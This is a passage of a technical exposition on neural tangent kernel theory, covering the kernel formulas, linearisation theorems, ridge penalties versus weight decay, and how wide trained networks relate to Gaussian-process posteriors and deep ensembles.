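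NNGP = (sin φ + (π − φ)cos φ)/π,

NTK = NNGP + cos φ · (π − φ)/π.

The factor (π − φ)/π is twice the share of hidden units that are active on both inputs. At an angle of 60 degrees, a third of the units are active on both, so the factor is 2/3.

| Cosine of the angle | NNGP kernel | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.942 |
| 0 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| −0.5 | 0.109 | −0.058 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |

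The NTK is not proportional to the NNGP kernel. At a cosine of 0.5 between inputs, the NTK falls to 0.47 of its value at equal inputs, and the NNGP kernel to 0.61. This difference affects which patterns the network learns quickly. Lee and colleagues note that if only the output weights are trained, the tangent kernel is the NNGP kernel. With two training inputs at a cosine of 0.5, the eigenvalues are then 1.61 for the pattern in which both labels agree and 0.39 for the contrast between them. Training both layers raises these to 2.94 and 1.06, so the network learns the shared pattern 1.8 times as fast and the contrast 2.7 times as fast.

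Adding a second hidden layer applies the recursion once more, which raises the NTK to 3 at equal inputs and to 1.35 at a cosine of 0.5. In this scaling, each further layer adds 1 at equal inputs.

Jacot and colleagues also proved that the limiting NTK is positive definite on inputs of unit length if the network has biases, at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial σ. The kernel matrix K of any set of distinct unit-length inputs is therefore invertible, and a wide enough network can fit any labels.

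### The linearisation theorem

A kernel that is fixed at initialisation also has to survive training. Jacot and colleagues proved that it does over any fixed stretch of training time, by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. The theorem of Lee and colleagues lets all the layers widen together and covers the whole of training. It assumes the following:

- The loss is squared error, on a fixed set of n distinct training inputs.
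- Training is gradient flow, or full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel matrix K.
- K is positive definite, so λ_min > 0.
- The network is fully connected, its depth is fixed, and all its hidden layers have the same width m, which goes to infinity.
- The function σ has a bounded slope with no sudden jumps. This rules out ReLU.
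- The weights start as independent Gaussian draws, and each layer divides its sum by the square root of the number of terms. This is the NTK parametrisation.

Then, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the network's output at any test input of length at most 1 stays within a constant times 1/√m of its linearisation's output throughout training. The kernel matrix also stays within a constant times 1/√m of its initial value.

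The condition on parametrisation is less restrictive than it looks. Practitioners usually leave out the division and start the weights with a variance of 1/m instead. The starting function is the same, but the slopes are larger, and Lee and colleagues proved that the theorem still holds if the learning rate shrinks as 1/m. (Other choices, such as dividing the output by m instead of √m, can lead to limits in which the hidden units keep changing.)

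The proof must avoid circular reasoning. The kernel barely changes if the parameters stay close to their starting values, and the parameters stay close if the error shrinks fast enough, but the error is only guaranteed to shrink fast if the kernel barely changes. Lee and colleagues consider a ball around the starting parameters, small enough that no eigenvalue of K_t can fall below λ_min/3 inside it. While the parameters are in the ball, the error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λ_min t/3). This limits the total distance they can travel, and for large m that distance is less than the ball's radius, so they never leave. Grönwall's inequality, a standard result for differential equations, then shows that the small change in the kernel causes only a small difference between the outputs.

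The constants depend on the depth, on n and on the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. One of the proof's requirements is a width proportional to 1/λ_min⁴, so halving λ_min multiplies that width by 16. Nearly identical training inputs make λ_min small. In the ReLU example, two inputs separated by a small angle φ give a λ_min of about φ/π. These widths are sufficient, but real networks may need far less.

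Arora and colleagues proved a companion result for ReLU networks, which compares the trained network with kernel regression directly. If the width is at least a certain polynomial in n, the depth, 1/λ_min and the accuracy wanted, the fully trained network's prediction at a given test input is close to k(x, X)K⁻¹y. They multiply the network's output by a small constant so that it starts near zero. Without this, the starting function f_0 stays in the formula, and a wide network under gradient flow follows

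f_t(x) = f_0(x) + k(x, X)K⁻¹(I − exp(−Kt))(y − f_0(X)).

This is the path of kernel regression, except that it starts from f_0 and fits the difference between the labels and f_0.

### Curvature and output scale

There are other ways to keep a kernel constant besides making the network wide. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, introduced the name lazy training for training in which a model behaves like its linearisation around the starting point. They showed that essentially any parametric model can be trained this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

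Suppose the one-parameter model f(w) = α(w² − 1) starts at w = 1, where its output is 0, and is trained to output 1. The tangent kernel is the squared slope, 4α²w². Training ends when w² = 1 + 1/α, so the kernel grows by a fraction 1/α. It doubles when α = 1 but grows by only 1% when α = 100. With a larger α, w has to move less to reach the target, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough distance.

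Liu and colleagues put both cases under one criterion, which they take from Chizat and co-workers. The kernel is nearly constant when

(initial error) × (curvature)/(slope)²

is much smaller than 1. Multiplying a model by α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared slope by α², while the initial error stays the same if the output starts at zero. The product therefore shrinks as 1/α. In a wide network nobody rescales anything. The initial error and the slope are both of order one, and the product is small because the curvature is.

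They object to the common explanation of the NTK results by output scale. Wide networks in the usual setup start with outputs of order one, not zero, and multiplying a model by α amounts to dividing the labels by α, which practitioners don't do. This seems right about the mechanism in wide networks, but the more general point of Chizat and co-workers still holds, since a narrow network can be lazy too. In one of their experiments, a two-layer ReLU network became lazy when its random starting weights were large. The criterion also explains why the theorem of Arora and colleagues for ReLU networks requires a greater width when the output is shrunk to start near zero, since shrinking it makes the network less lazy.

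Width alone does not always keep the kernel fixed. Liu and colleagues show that the kernel of a wide network does not become constant if the output layer is nonlinear. Suppose the output is s(f(x)), where f is a standard wide network and s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps its output to between 0 and 1. The gradient with respect to the parameters is then multiplied by s'(f(x)), so the kernel between two inputs is s'(f(x))s'(f(x')) times the kernel of f. If training moves f from 0 to 2 at some input, the kernel of that input with itself falls by 82%, however wide the network is. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network also generally prevents the network from becoming nearly linear in its parameters, even if that layer is itself linear. Such networks can still train successfully, and Liu and colleagues give examples in which gradient descent provably fits the data while the kernel changes substantially.

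### When the conditions fail

Large learning rates break the approximation in a way that extra width can't repair. Take a network with no nonlinearity, f = (1/√m) Σ_j u_j v_j, and a single training example with input 1 and label 0. Its tangent kernel is the single number K = Σ_j (u_j² + v_j²)/m, which starts near 2. Writing out one step of gradient descent gives exact updates for both quantities:

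f ← f · (1 − ηK + η²f²/m),

K ← K − (4 − ηK)ηf²/m.

In the linearised network, each step multiplies f by 1 − ηK, and the kernel K never changes. If η is below 2/K, f shrinks, the extra terms in the real network stay of order 1/m, and the two networks agree. If η is above 2/K, the linearised network diverges. The real network also starts to diverge, but once f² is comparable to m, the extra terms are no longer small. As long as ηK is below 4, they reduce K until it falls below 2/η and f can shrink again.

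With m = 100, η = 1.2 and a starting output of 1, the output oscillates and reaches a magnitude of 2.8 after four steps, while K falls from 2. One step later K is below 2/η = 1.67. The output then decays, and K settles near 1.19. Researchers call this behaviour a catapult. The linearised network's output, by contrast, has grown to about 29 by the tenth step. In a wider network the oscillations have to grow larger before they affect the kernel, but K must still end up below 2/η, so it changes by an amount of order one at every width. If η is above 4/K, the original network diverges as well.

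Depth is a problem because each layer adds its own randomness. In a ReLU network with the scaling above, each layer multiplies the squared length of the vector of unit activities by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/m. After L layers, the squared length therefore has variance (1 + 5/m)^L − 1. This squared length is also the output weights' contribution to the tangent kernel at equal inputs. With 10 layers of 1,000 units each, the variance is about 0.05, and it goes to zero as the width grows. But if the depth grows too, with one layer for every ten units of width, the variance stays near 0.65 however large the network is. The kernel then does not converge to a fixed function, even before training begins. Arora and colleagues give a width that is sufficient to avoid this in ReLU networks, and it grows as the sixth power of the number of hidden layers. The width needed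 is probably smaller, since the calculation here suggests that the ratio of depth to width is what matters.

Cross-entropy loss is never exactly zero. It keeps falling as the outputs become more extreme, so the parameters never stop moving. With one example of the positive class and a fixed kernel value K, the output u follows du/dt = K/(1 + exp(u)) and eventually grows like log(Kt). The distance the parameters move also grows like log t, and the bound on the linearisation's error grows like (log t)²/√m. A wide enough network is therefore close to its linearisation at any fixed time, but if the width is fixed, the bound eventually becomes too large to guarantee this. With squared error, the parameters move only a finite distance because the error shrinks exponentially.

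Lee and colleagues saw this in tanh networks trained to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images. The outputs of the network and its linearisation diverged late in training, and this happened later in wider networks. The gap became much worse when the two had already diverged before the outputs began to grow steadily. The predicted class depends only on which output is largest, so a growing gap need not change it, and the failure may matter less for accuracy than for confidence.

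The number of examples also has to stay fixed while the width grows. Adding examples tends to lower λ_min and gives the network more to fit. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between networks and their linearisations widened with dataset size, though a wider network could offset this. Practitioners usually enlarge the data and the network together, a case the theorem does not cover.

### Is every trained model a kernel machine?

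The tangent-kernel identity needs none of these conditions. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), Pedro Domingos used it to argue for a much broader conclusion, that the claim in the title holds for any architecture. In his view, a network's weights are a superposition of the training examples in a feature space, and the network predicts by comparing a new input with those stored examples. He contrasts this with the standard view that deep learning discovers new representations of the data.

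The argument starts by adding up the identity over training, from time 0 to time T:

f_T(x) = f_0(x) − Σ_i ∫ k_t(x, x_i)(f_t(x_i) − y_i) dt.

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, prove the formula in this form, for a general loss averaged over the examples. It is exact under gradient flow. Domingos defines the path kernel as P(x, x') = ∫ k_t(x, x') dt, the tangent kernel accumulated along the whole training path. Dividing and multiplying each term by P(x, x_i) gives

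f_T(x) = f_0(x) + Σ_i a_i(x)P(x, x_i),

where −a_i(x) is an average of the error on example i over training, weighted by k_t(x, x_i).

This expression has the form of a kernel machine, except that its coefficients depend on the input x, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. In a kernel machine they are fixed numbers, one per training example. If a coefficient may vary freely with x, one can write any function as a(x)P(x, x_1) wherever P(x, x_1) is not zero, so the form alone does not restrict which functions the expression can represent.

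The model f(x; w) = wx + w²x² starts at w = 0 and is trained on one example with input 1 and label 2. Gradient flow takes w to 1, so the model learns x + x². Its derivative with respect to w is then x + 2x², and k_t(x, 1) settles at 3(x + 2x²). If the flow continues after the model has converged, the function stays the same, but the path kernel keeps growing and becomes nearly proportional to x + 2x². A true kernel machine with that kernel and one training example could only produce multiples of x + 2x². To produce x + x², the coefficient has to vary with x in proportion to (1 + x)/(1 + 2x), which makes it 38% larger at x = 0.1 than at x = 1.

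When the kernel stays fixed, it can be taken outside the integral. The coefficients then no longer depend on x, and the formula becomes ordinary kernel regression trained by gradient descent. So the claim is strictly true in the kernel regime, where earlier results already covered it.

Outside that regime, we can't use the path kernel to predict learning as we would a fixed kernel. The eigenvalues of a fixed kernel can be computed before training and don't depend on the labels, so we can use them to predict which labelings of the data the model will learn quickly. The path kernel depends on the labels and is available only after training. If Zhang and colleagues had computed it for their image network, they would have found one path kernel for the true labels and another for the random ones, and they couldn't have used either to predict which run would generalise. The formula is also compatible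 with the view that networks learn representations. It holds even if a network's features change completely during training, because k_t changes with them.

Guo and colleagues extend the formula to the methods used to train networks in practice. They approximate stochastic gradient descent by a continuous random process and evaluate the tangent kernel along it. The formula then holds for the network's output averaged over the random choice of batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. With momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, the kernel becomes an inner product of gradients at two different times, with a weight that decays exponentially with the gap between them. RMSprop and Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter, change the inner product so that parameters with large recent gradients count for less. The proofs assume a smooth network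 and so exclude ReLU.

This makes the interpolation formula more realistic, but the kernel still comes from the training run, and with Adam it also depends on the optimiser's running record of past gradients. Guo and colleagues write that the equivalence with a fixed kernel breaks down at finite width. Their formula is more useful for analysing a finished run, because it splits a prediction into contributions from individual training examples. Two inputs count as similar when the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters align, so inputs that look nothing alike can still count as similar.

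## What the ridge penalty corresponds to in a network

Training a wide network to convergence by plain gradient descent corresponds to kernel regression with δ = 0, which fits every label exactly, including the noise. Stopping early acts roughly like a ridge penalty, but no single δ reproduces it. To get kernel ridge regression itself, we have to change the network's loss, and we can do this by adding a penalty on how far the weights move from their starting values. Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, doesn't work because it eventually drives the network's output to zero in the infinite-width limit.

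### Penalising distance from the starting weights

Let f_0 be the function that the network computes before training, let φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀) be its slopes there, and let w = θ − θ₀ be the change in the weights. The linearised network predicts f_0(x) + w · φ(x). Adding the penalty ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² to the squared loss gives

½ Σ_i (w · φ(x_i) − (y_i − f_0(x_i)))² + ½β‖w‖².

This is the kernel ridge regression objective with δ = β, except that the labels are now y_i − f_0(x_i), the part that the initial network gets wrong. Training starts at w = 0 and ends at

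f(x) = f_0(x) + k(x, X)(K + βI)⁻¹(y − f_0(X)).

The penalty therefore limits how far the function moves from f_0, rather than the size of the function itself, and the effect of the random start never fades. In the earlier two-point example with δ = 0.5, the test prediction was 0.450. If the network instead starts with outputs of 0.4 and −0.2 at the training inputs and 0.3 at the test input, the prediction becomes 0.620. With the penalty, some of the random start remains even at the training inputs, where training without the penalty removes it.

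Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, proposed this penalty as an alternative to early stopping when some labels are wrong. They also proposed a method without a penalty term, which adds a trainable number b_i for each training example, fits the label with f(x_i) + √δ·b_i, and discards the b_i after training. This amounts to giving each example an extra feature of size √δ that no other input shares. The extra features add δ to each diagonal entry of K and leave the kernel values between training and test inputs unchanged, so ridgeless regression with them gives the same predictions as ridge regression with strength δ on the original features. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a linearised network, the weights follow the same path under both methods.

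They also bounded the test error of the resulting kernel ridge regression on clean labels. Apart from terms that vanish as n grows, the bound is roughly

½√δ · √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) + (constant) × σ/√δ,

where y holds the clean labels and σ is the size of the noise. A larger δ reduces the second term and increases the first, so δ has to grow slowly with n for both to vanish. The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared norm of the function that fits the clean labels. This avoids the problem that Belkin and colleagues found with norm-based bounds, where the norm needed to fit noisy labels grows too fast. But the bound is only useful if the clean labels have a small norm under the kernel.

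In experiments on two-class tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10, both methods did about as well as early stopping and better than training to convergence without regularisation. Hu and colleagues then gave 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, with squared loss. Early stopping reached 78.7% accuracy on clean test images, and the method with extra variables reached 83.9% at the end of training. They write that this network was probably outside the kernel regime, so their theory does not explain this result.

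### Does the penalised network stay close to its linearisation?

Hu and colleagues assumed that a wide network stays close to its linearisation when trained with the ridge penalty. Lee and colleagues proved this for training without the penalty, but their proof doesn't cover the penalised case because it relies on the training error shrinking to zero. With the penalty, a fraction β/(λ_i + β) of the initial error in mode i remains permanently, so a bound on the weights' speed based on the training error doesn't rule out indefinite drift.

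Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, closed this gap by following the gradient of the whole penalised loss, which does go to zero. Call it g. Under gradient flow the weights move with velocity −g, and

d‖g‖²/dt = −2gᵀHg, where H = Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)∇²f(x_i) + Σ_i ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ + βI.

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the penalised loss. If all its eigenvalues are positive, g shrinks. The proof then goes as follows:

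1. Only the first sum in H can have negative eigenvalues, and their size is at most the training error times the network's curvature.
2. The training error, measured as the length of the vector of errors, never exceeds its starting value R. This is because the penalised loss never rises under gradient flow and the penalty starts at zero.
3. Within a fixed distance of the starting weights, the curvature is at most of order (log m)^c/√m, where c depends on the architecture. For large enough m, the first sum therefore can't cancel more than half of β, and every eigenvalue of H is at least β/2.
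4. The gradient then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−βt/2), so the weights travel at most 2BR/β in total, where B is a bound on the slopes at the training inputs. This distance doesn't depend on the width, so a wide enough network never leaves the region where step 3 applies.

It follows that the predictions of the network and its linearisation differ by at most a constant times (log m)^c/√m, at every training time and for every input of length at most 1. (There is also a shorter way to bound the distance. Since ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² can't exceed the initial loss ½R², the weights never end up further than R/√β from their start.)

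With a positive β, the theorem no longer needs the smallest eigenvalue of K to be positive, because the penalty supplies the lower bound that this eigenvalue provided before, though the constants grow as β shrinks. The theorem still assumes a fixed number of examples and excludes ReLU, as the earlier one did. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also prove a version for gradient descent with very small finite steps. If λ_max = 99 and β = 1, the linearised network converges for any learning rate below 0.02, while the proof requires a rate of at most 0.0000125. This gap probably reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of real networks.

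The penalty also depends on how the network is parametrised. The theorem uses the NTK parametrisation, which divides each sum by the square root of its number of terms. In a network without this division, the equivalent penalty multiplies the squared movement of each hidden-layer and output weight by m and that of each first-layer weight by d, the number of input coordinates. It does not rescale the bias terms. The learning rates must be divided by the same factors. A uniform distance penalty on such a network is therefore a far weaker ridge on most of the weights than β suggests.

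### What happens as the width grows

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested the theorem on fully connected networks trained by full-batch gradient descent. One task was synthetic, with a few hundred noisy samples of sin(x) + cos(2x) and inputs of various dimensions. The others were the standard regression benchmarks Airline, Taxi and UCI Year. For each network they computed the kernel ridge regression solution, then measured the distance between the trained weights and the solution's weights, and the largest gap between the two sets of predictions on a validation set.

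Both gaps were noticeable in narrow networks and shrank as the width increased, on all four tasks, with five random seeds each. The same happened on the synthetic task with other depths and values of β. These results support the theorem's main prediction but do not precisely test the rate. The computation needed to calculate and invert the kernel matrix prevented experiments with greater widths, depths or dataset sizes. Training the network took much less computation, which is one reason to want the equivalence.

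On Kin8nm, another regression benchmark, a wide network with no regularisation had a test root-mean-square error of 0.788, and the penalised network had 0.099. The penalised network also had its random initial outputs removed, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. A Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, a common general-purpose choice, had a lower error than both, 0.075, even though it used an approximation based on 200 points.

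### Why weight decay is different

Weight decay adds ½μ‖θ‖² to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero instead of towards its starting value. If the output is θ · φ(x) with fixed features, weight decay gives kernel ridge regression with δ = μ. But in a wide network the weights start at order one, and fitting the data changes each of them by only about 1/√m, so over any fixed time weight decay moves them much further than fitting the data does.

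Consider a ReLU network with p layers of weights and no biases. Multiplying all the weights by a multiplies the output by a^p, its slopes by a^(p−1), and the tangent kernel by a^(2(p−1)). In the infinite-width limit, weight decay shrinks the weights as exp(−μt), and the kernel shrinks with them. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization*, derived the resulting equation:

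df(x)/dt = −exp(−2(p − 1)μt) Σ_i k_0(x, x_i)(f(x_i) − y_i) − pμf(x),

where k_0 is the kernel at the start. (The derivation relies on a conjecture about very wide networks, which has a proof for polynomial σ and numerical support for the common choices.) With p = 1 the kernel stays fixed and the flow ends at the ridge solution. With two or more layers, the first term, which fits the data, fades away. The second keeps shrinking the function, and the predictions on the training set go to zero.

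For example, a two-layer network with μ = 0.01 that starts at zero has fitted 98% of a mode with eigenvalue 1 by t = 10, but the fitted fraction falls to 88% by t = 100, 58% by t = 200 and 23% by t = 300. With the distance penalty at β = 0.01, the fraction settles at 99%.

The network follows the ridge path until a time of order 1/μ, so weight decay combined with early stopping can still give a sensible fit. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari saw this in a two-layer ReLU network of width 100,000, trained to separate even from odd MNIST digits. Its training loss tracked that of the linear model until the linear model had nearly finished training, and then rose. At very late times the network's output did not decay all the way to zero, which they attribute to the finite width. They also trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with a wide range of penalties, and found that the time to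 the best test accuracy was roughly proportional to 1/μ.

The collapse to zero is specific to the kernel regime. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a different infinite-width limit, in which the hidden units keep changing during training, and shows that with enough feature learning a network with weight decay converges to a non-zero function. In ReLU networks of width 1,000, stronger feature learning led to a lower final loss. The success of weight decay in practice is therefore not evidence that practical networks perform kernel ridge regression.

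### Penalties in networks that learn features

Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, argue that the distance penalty does not act like a ridge in networks that learn features, as practical networks do. In the kernel regime, as β goes to zero, the penalised solution approaches the one that plain gradient flow reaches. They prove that this generally fails in feature-learning networks, however weak the penalty.

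With a fixed kernel, plain gradient flow finds the smallest-norm solution because every step uses the same n feature vectors. If the features change during training, early steps use different feature vectors from late ones, and the total change in the weights usually has some component along a direction that doesn't affect the training predictions. The penalty can then move the weights along that direction, closer to their starting point, without increasing the training error. A weaker penalty makes this movement slower but doesn't prevent it.

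Whittle and colleagues illustrate this with the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x and one training example, with input 1 and label 1. Every setting with θ₁θ₂ = 1 fits it. Starting from (1, 0), plain gradient flow conserves θ₁² − θ₂² and ends at (1.27, 0.79). A vanishingly weak penalty on distance from the start leads to the closest solution, (1.38, 0.72), while weight decay leads to (1, 1). All three settings give the same function, f(x) = x, so moving between them is harmless in this model. In a larger network, settings that give the same outputs on the training inputs can give different outputs on other inputs.

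The second method of Hu and colleagues should not cause this slide, because its extra variables affect the weights only through the remaining errors, which vanish as training converges. The two methods are equivalent only while the network stays linear in its weights.

Whittle and colleagues propose replacing the distance penalty with geodesic ridge, which measures distance along the curved surface that gradient flow follows through parameter space. They call it "canonical" because it is the only penalty that satisfies their axioms. The axioms matter because the paper also shows that, even in the kernel regime, infinitely many quadratic penalties share the same limit as their strength goes to zero. With a fixed kernel the surface is flat, and geodesic ridge reduces to the ordinary distance penalty.

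Geodesic ridge takes too much computation for large networks, so arc ridge approximates it by the squared length of the training path. The gradient of arc ridge always points directly against the gradient of the loss, so the network follows the same path as it would without a penalty and stops when the two gradients balance. Arc ridge is therefore a form of early stopping with a rule based on the estimated noise instead of held-out data. In the kernel regime, it gives a stopped gradient flow, which is close but not identical to kernel ridge regression.

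Whittle and colleagues compared the penalties by fine-tuning two pretrained networks on noisy labels, one to predict age from photographs of faces and the other review scores from text. Strong weight decay and strong distance penalties both raised the test error sharply, while strong arc ridge raised it only mildly. With weak penalties and early stopping, all three did about equally well. They attribute the higher error to the loss of useful pretrained features. That is plausible for weight decay, but a very strong distance penalty holds the weights near their pretrained values, so underfitting could account for at least part of its error. The theorem shows only that the penalised solution differs from the one gradient flow finds. Whether the penalised solution predicts worse depends on how well the starting features suit the task, and Whittle and colleagues note that the drift can help,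 as in grokking, where a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

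## The trained network as a Gaussian-process posterior mean

The kernel ridge prediction is also the posterior mean of a Gaussian process, with the ridge parameter δ as the variance of the label noise. A wide network trained by gradient descent computes nearly the same formula. After a correction for its random initialisation, its prediction can be treated as the posterior mean, but training does not reproduce the Bayesian posterior's uncertainty.

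### Conditioning a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions f whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It has a prior mean, here zero, and a covariance k(x, x'), which can be any kernel. When k(x, x') is large, f(x) and f(x') tend to be high or low together, so observing one greatly narrows the likely values of the other.

Suppose each label is f(x_i) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance δ. The labels then have covariance K + δI, and their covariance with f(x) is k(x, X). Let

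q(x) = k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹,

and split f(x) into q(x)y and a remainder, f(x) − q(x)y. The covariance between the remainder and the labels is k(x, X) − q(x)(K + δI) = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the labels carry no information about the remainder. Once we know the labels, f(x) is therefore Gaussian with

mean = k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹y,

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹k(X, x).

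The posterior mean is the kernel ridge prediction. The Gaussian process also gives a variance, which depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

If k(x, x) = 1 at the test input in the earlier two-point example, f(x) has variance 1 before any data are observed. With noiseless labels, the posterior mean is then 0.667 and the variance is 0.307. With noise of variance 0.5, the mean is 0.450 and the variance is 0.490. Gradient descent reaches the same two means, provided that the second run includes the penalty on distance from the starting weights, but it doesn't compute either variance.

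Accurate predictions do not show that the variance is right, either. Multiplying the kernel by 4 leaves the noiseless mean at 0.667 but raises the variance to 1.227.

### Mean, most probable function and random draw

"The Bayesian answer" can refer to the posterior mean, the most probable function or a random draw from the posterior. Suppose the posterior gives f(x) = x probability 0.6 and f(x) = −x probability 0.4. The posterior mean is 0.2x, which is neither function. The most probable function is x, and a random draw is x 60% of the time and −x otherwise.

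At x = 1, the expected squared error is 0.96 for the mean, 1.6 for the most probable function and 1.92 for a sample. But the mean is never the correct function, while the most probable function is correct 60% of the time and a sample is correct 52% of the time.

The posterior mean minimises expected squared error, because the expected squared error of any prediction is the posterior variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the posterior mean. This assumes that the prior and the noise level are correct. If the true function comes from some other distribution, a different kernel may predict better.

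At any finite set of inputs, a GP posterior is a single Gaussian, so it cannot have two separate peaks like the one above. Its density is highest at its mean, so the posterior mean is also the most probable function. Posterior samples still differ from the mean. In the noiseless example, samples at the test input have mean 0.667 and standard deviation 0.55, and predicting with a sample instead of the mean doubles the expected squared error from 0.307 to 0.613.

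Samples are also much rougher than the mean. In a draw from the prior, the coefficient of each eigenmode has variance λ_i, where λ_i is now an eigenvalue of the kernel over the whole input distribution. The squared norm is the sum of the squared coefficients, each divided by its λ_i, so every mode adds 1 on average and infinitely many modes make the norm infinite. The posterior mean has a finite norm because it is a weighted sum of n kernel functions, but samples still have infinite norm after conditioning on n labels.

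The posterior mean is also the most probable function because the noise is Gaussian, which corresponds to squared loss. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) covers other losses. In that paper, a linearised network with a penalty on distance from its starting point minimises the loss plus ½β‖f − f_0‖², where f_0 is the starting function. With cross-entropy, the result is still the most probable function under a GP prior, but the posterior is no longer Gaussian and its mean is a different function. For a single positive example with β = 1, a prior mean of zero and a prior variance of 1, the most probable output is 0.401 and the mean is 0.413.

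### What one trained network computes

From here on, let k be the NTK and K its matrix on the training inputs. The earlier formula for a fully trained wide network, f_0(x) + k(x, X)K⁻¹(y − f_0(X)), separates into two terms:

f(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹y + [f_0(x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹f_0(X)].

The first term is the noiseless posterior mean of a GP whose covariance is the NTK (the NTK-GP). The bracket is the starting function's value f_0(x) minus the value that kernel regression would predict at x from f_0's values at the training inputs.

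If the network's output starts at zero everywhere, the leftover is zero and the trained network is exactly the posterior mean. From a random start, the trained network differs from the posterior mean by the leftover. In the two-point example, suppose the network initially outputs 0.3 and −0.2 at the training inputs and 0.1 at the test input. Kernel regression on the two training outputs predicts 0.147 at the test input, so the leftover is 0.1 − 0.147 = −0.047. The trained network fits both labels perfectly, but at the test input it predicts 0.620 instead of the posterior mean, 0.667.

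Random initialisation is equally likely to produce f_0 and −f_0, so the leftover contribution from f_0 has mean zero, and the average of many trained networks approaches the posterior mean. For an average of M independently trained networks, the variance of this leftover falls as 1/M.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues point out that a single network also has an exact Bayesian interpretation, as the posterior mean of a GP whose prior mean is f_0. This is correct, but it requires taking a randomly generated function as the best guess before seeing any data, which they note people seldom want to do.

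### Why the spread across starts is not the posterior variance

Practitioners often train several networks from different random starts, called a deep ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. If each trained network were a posterior sample, the disagreement would estimate the posterior variance.

For wide networks, we can calculate the disagreement. The starting function f_0 is a draw from a GP whose covariance is the NNGP kernel, C. With q = k(x, X)K⁻¹, the variance of the leftover across starts is

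C(x, x) − 2q C(X, x) + q C(X, X)qᵀ.

This reduces to the posterior variance of the NTK-GP if C equals k, but the two kernels generally differ. C is the covariance of the starting values, and k determines how training spreads each correction to other inputs.

Take the ReLU network with one hidden layer from before, with one training input and a test input at a cosine of 0.5 to it:

| Distribution at the test input | Mean, for label y | Variance |
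|---|---|---|
| NTK-GP posterior | 0.471y | 1.556 |
| Trained networks across random starts | 0.471y | 0.648 |
| NNGP posterior | 0.609y | 0.629 |

The trained networks have the mean of the NTK-GP posterior and a variance close to that of the NNGP posterior. They match neither distribution.

Lee and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on all the layers does not produce samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model. To see why in the small example, suppose some fixed prior had these networks as its posterior samples, whichever of the two inputs they trained on. The factor 0.471 applies in both directions, so the prior must have the same variance V at both inputs and a covariance of 0.471V between them. Conditioning on one value leaves a variance of V(1 − 0.471²) at the other input. This must equal 0.648, so V = 0.83. For two inputs at right angles, the same calculation gives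 V = 0.95. A prior can't have two different variances at the same input, so no such prior exists.

Lee and colleagues found in experiments that the mean and variance of an ensemble of finite networks followed their formulas closely throughout training. The NNGP posterior, which exact Bayesian inference on the same architecture would give, was similar to the distribution of trained networks but "noticeably different" from it.

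There are two exceptions. One is to freeze every layer except the last after random initialisation. The tangent kernel is then C itself, and each trained network is an exact sample from the noiseless NNGP posterior. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (Oliveira, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to choose which expensive simulations to run. Thompson sampling draws a function from the posterior, runs the simulation that looks best under that function, adds the result to the data and repeats. The paper draws each function by training a freshly initialised network, and its theory covers the case in which only the last linear layer is trained. The disadvantage is that the earlier layers supply random features rather than learned ones.

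The other exception is a network whose NTK is proportional to its NNGP kernel, because the constant factor cancels in q. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network with no nonlinearity and no biases. If it has L hidden layers, the recursion for the two kernels gives an NTK that is L + 1 times the NNGP kernel. Such a network can represent only linear functions, so this exception has little practical use.

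The argument is about infinitely wide networks trained by gradient flow. Chris Mingard and co-workers have tested whether finite networks trained by stochastic gradient descent resemble posterior samples.

### Ensembles that do sample the posterior

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a way to make the two kernels agree while still training every layer. The starting function's covariance, C, is only the last layer's contribution to the NTK, so it lacks the part that belongs to the earlier layers, k − C. They supply it by adding a fixed random function to each network:

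h(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · θ*.

Here θ* is a second, independent draw of random weights, with the last layer's weights set to zero. In the infinite-width limit, h has covariance k − C and is independent of f_0, so the sum f_0 + h starts with covariance k. Training does not change h, so the tangent kernel stays the same. Each network trained this way is a sample from the noiseless NTK-GP posterior. To allow for label noise of variance δ, the method also adds fresh noise of that variance to each network's labels and penalises distance from the starting weights.

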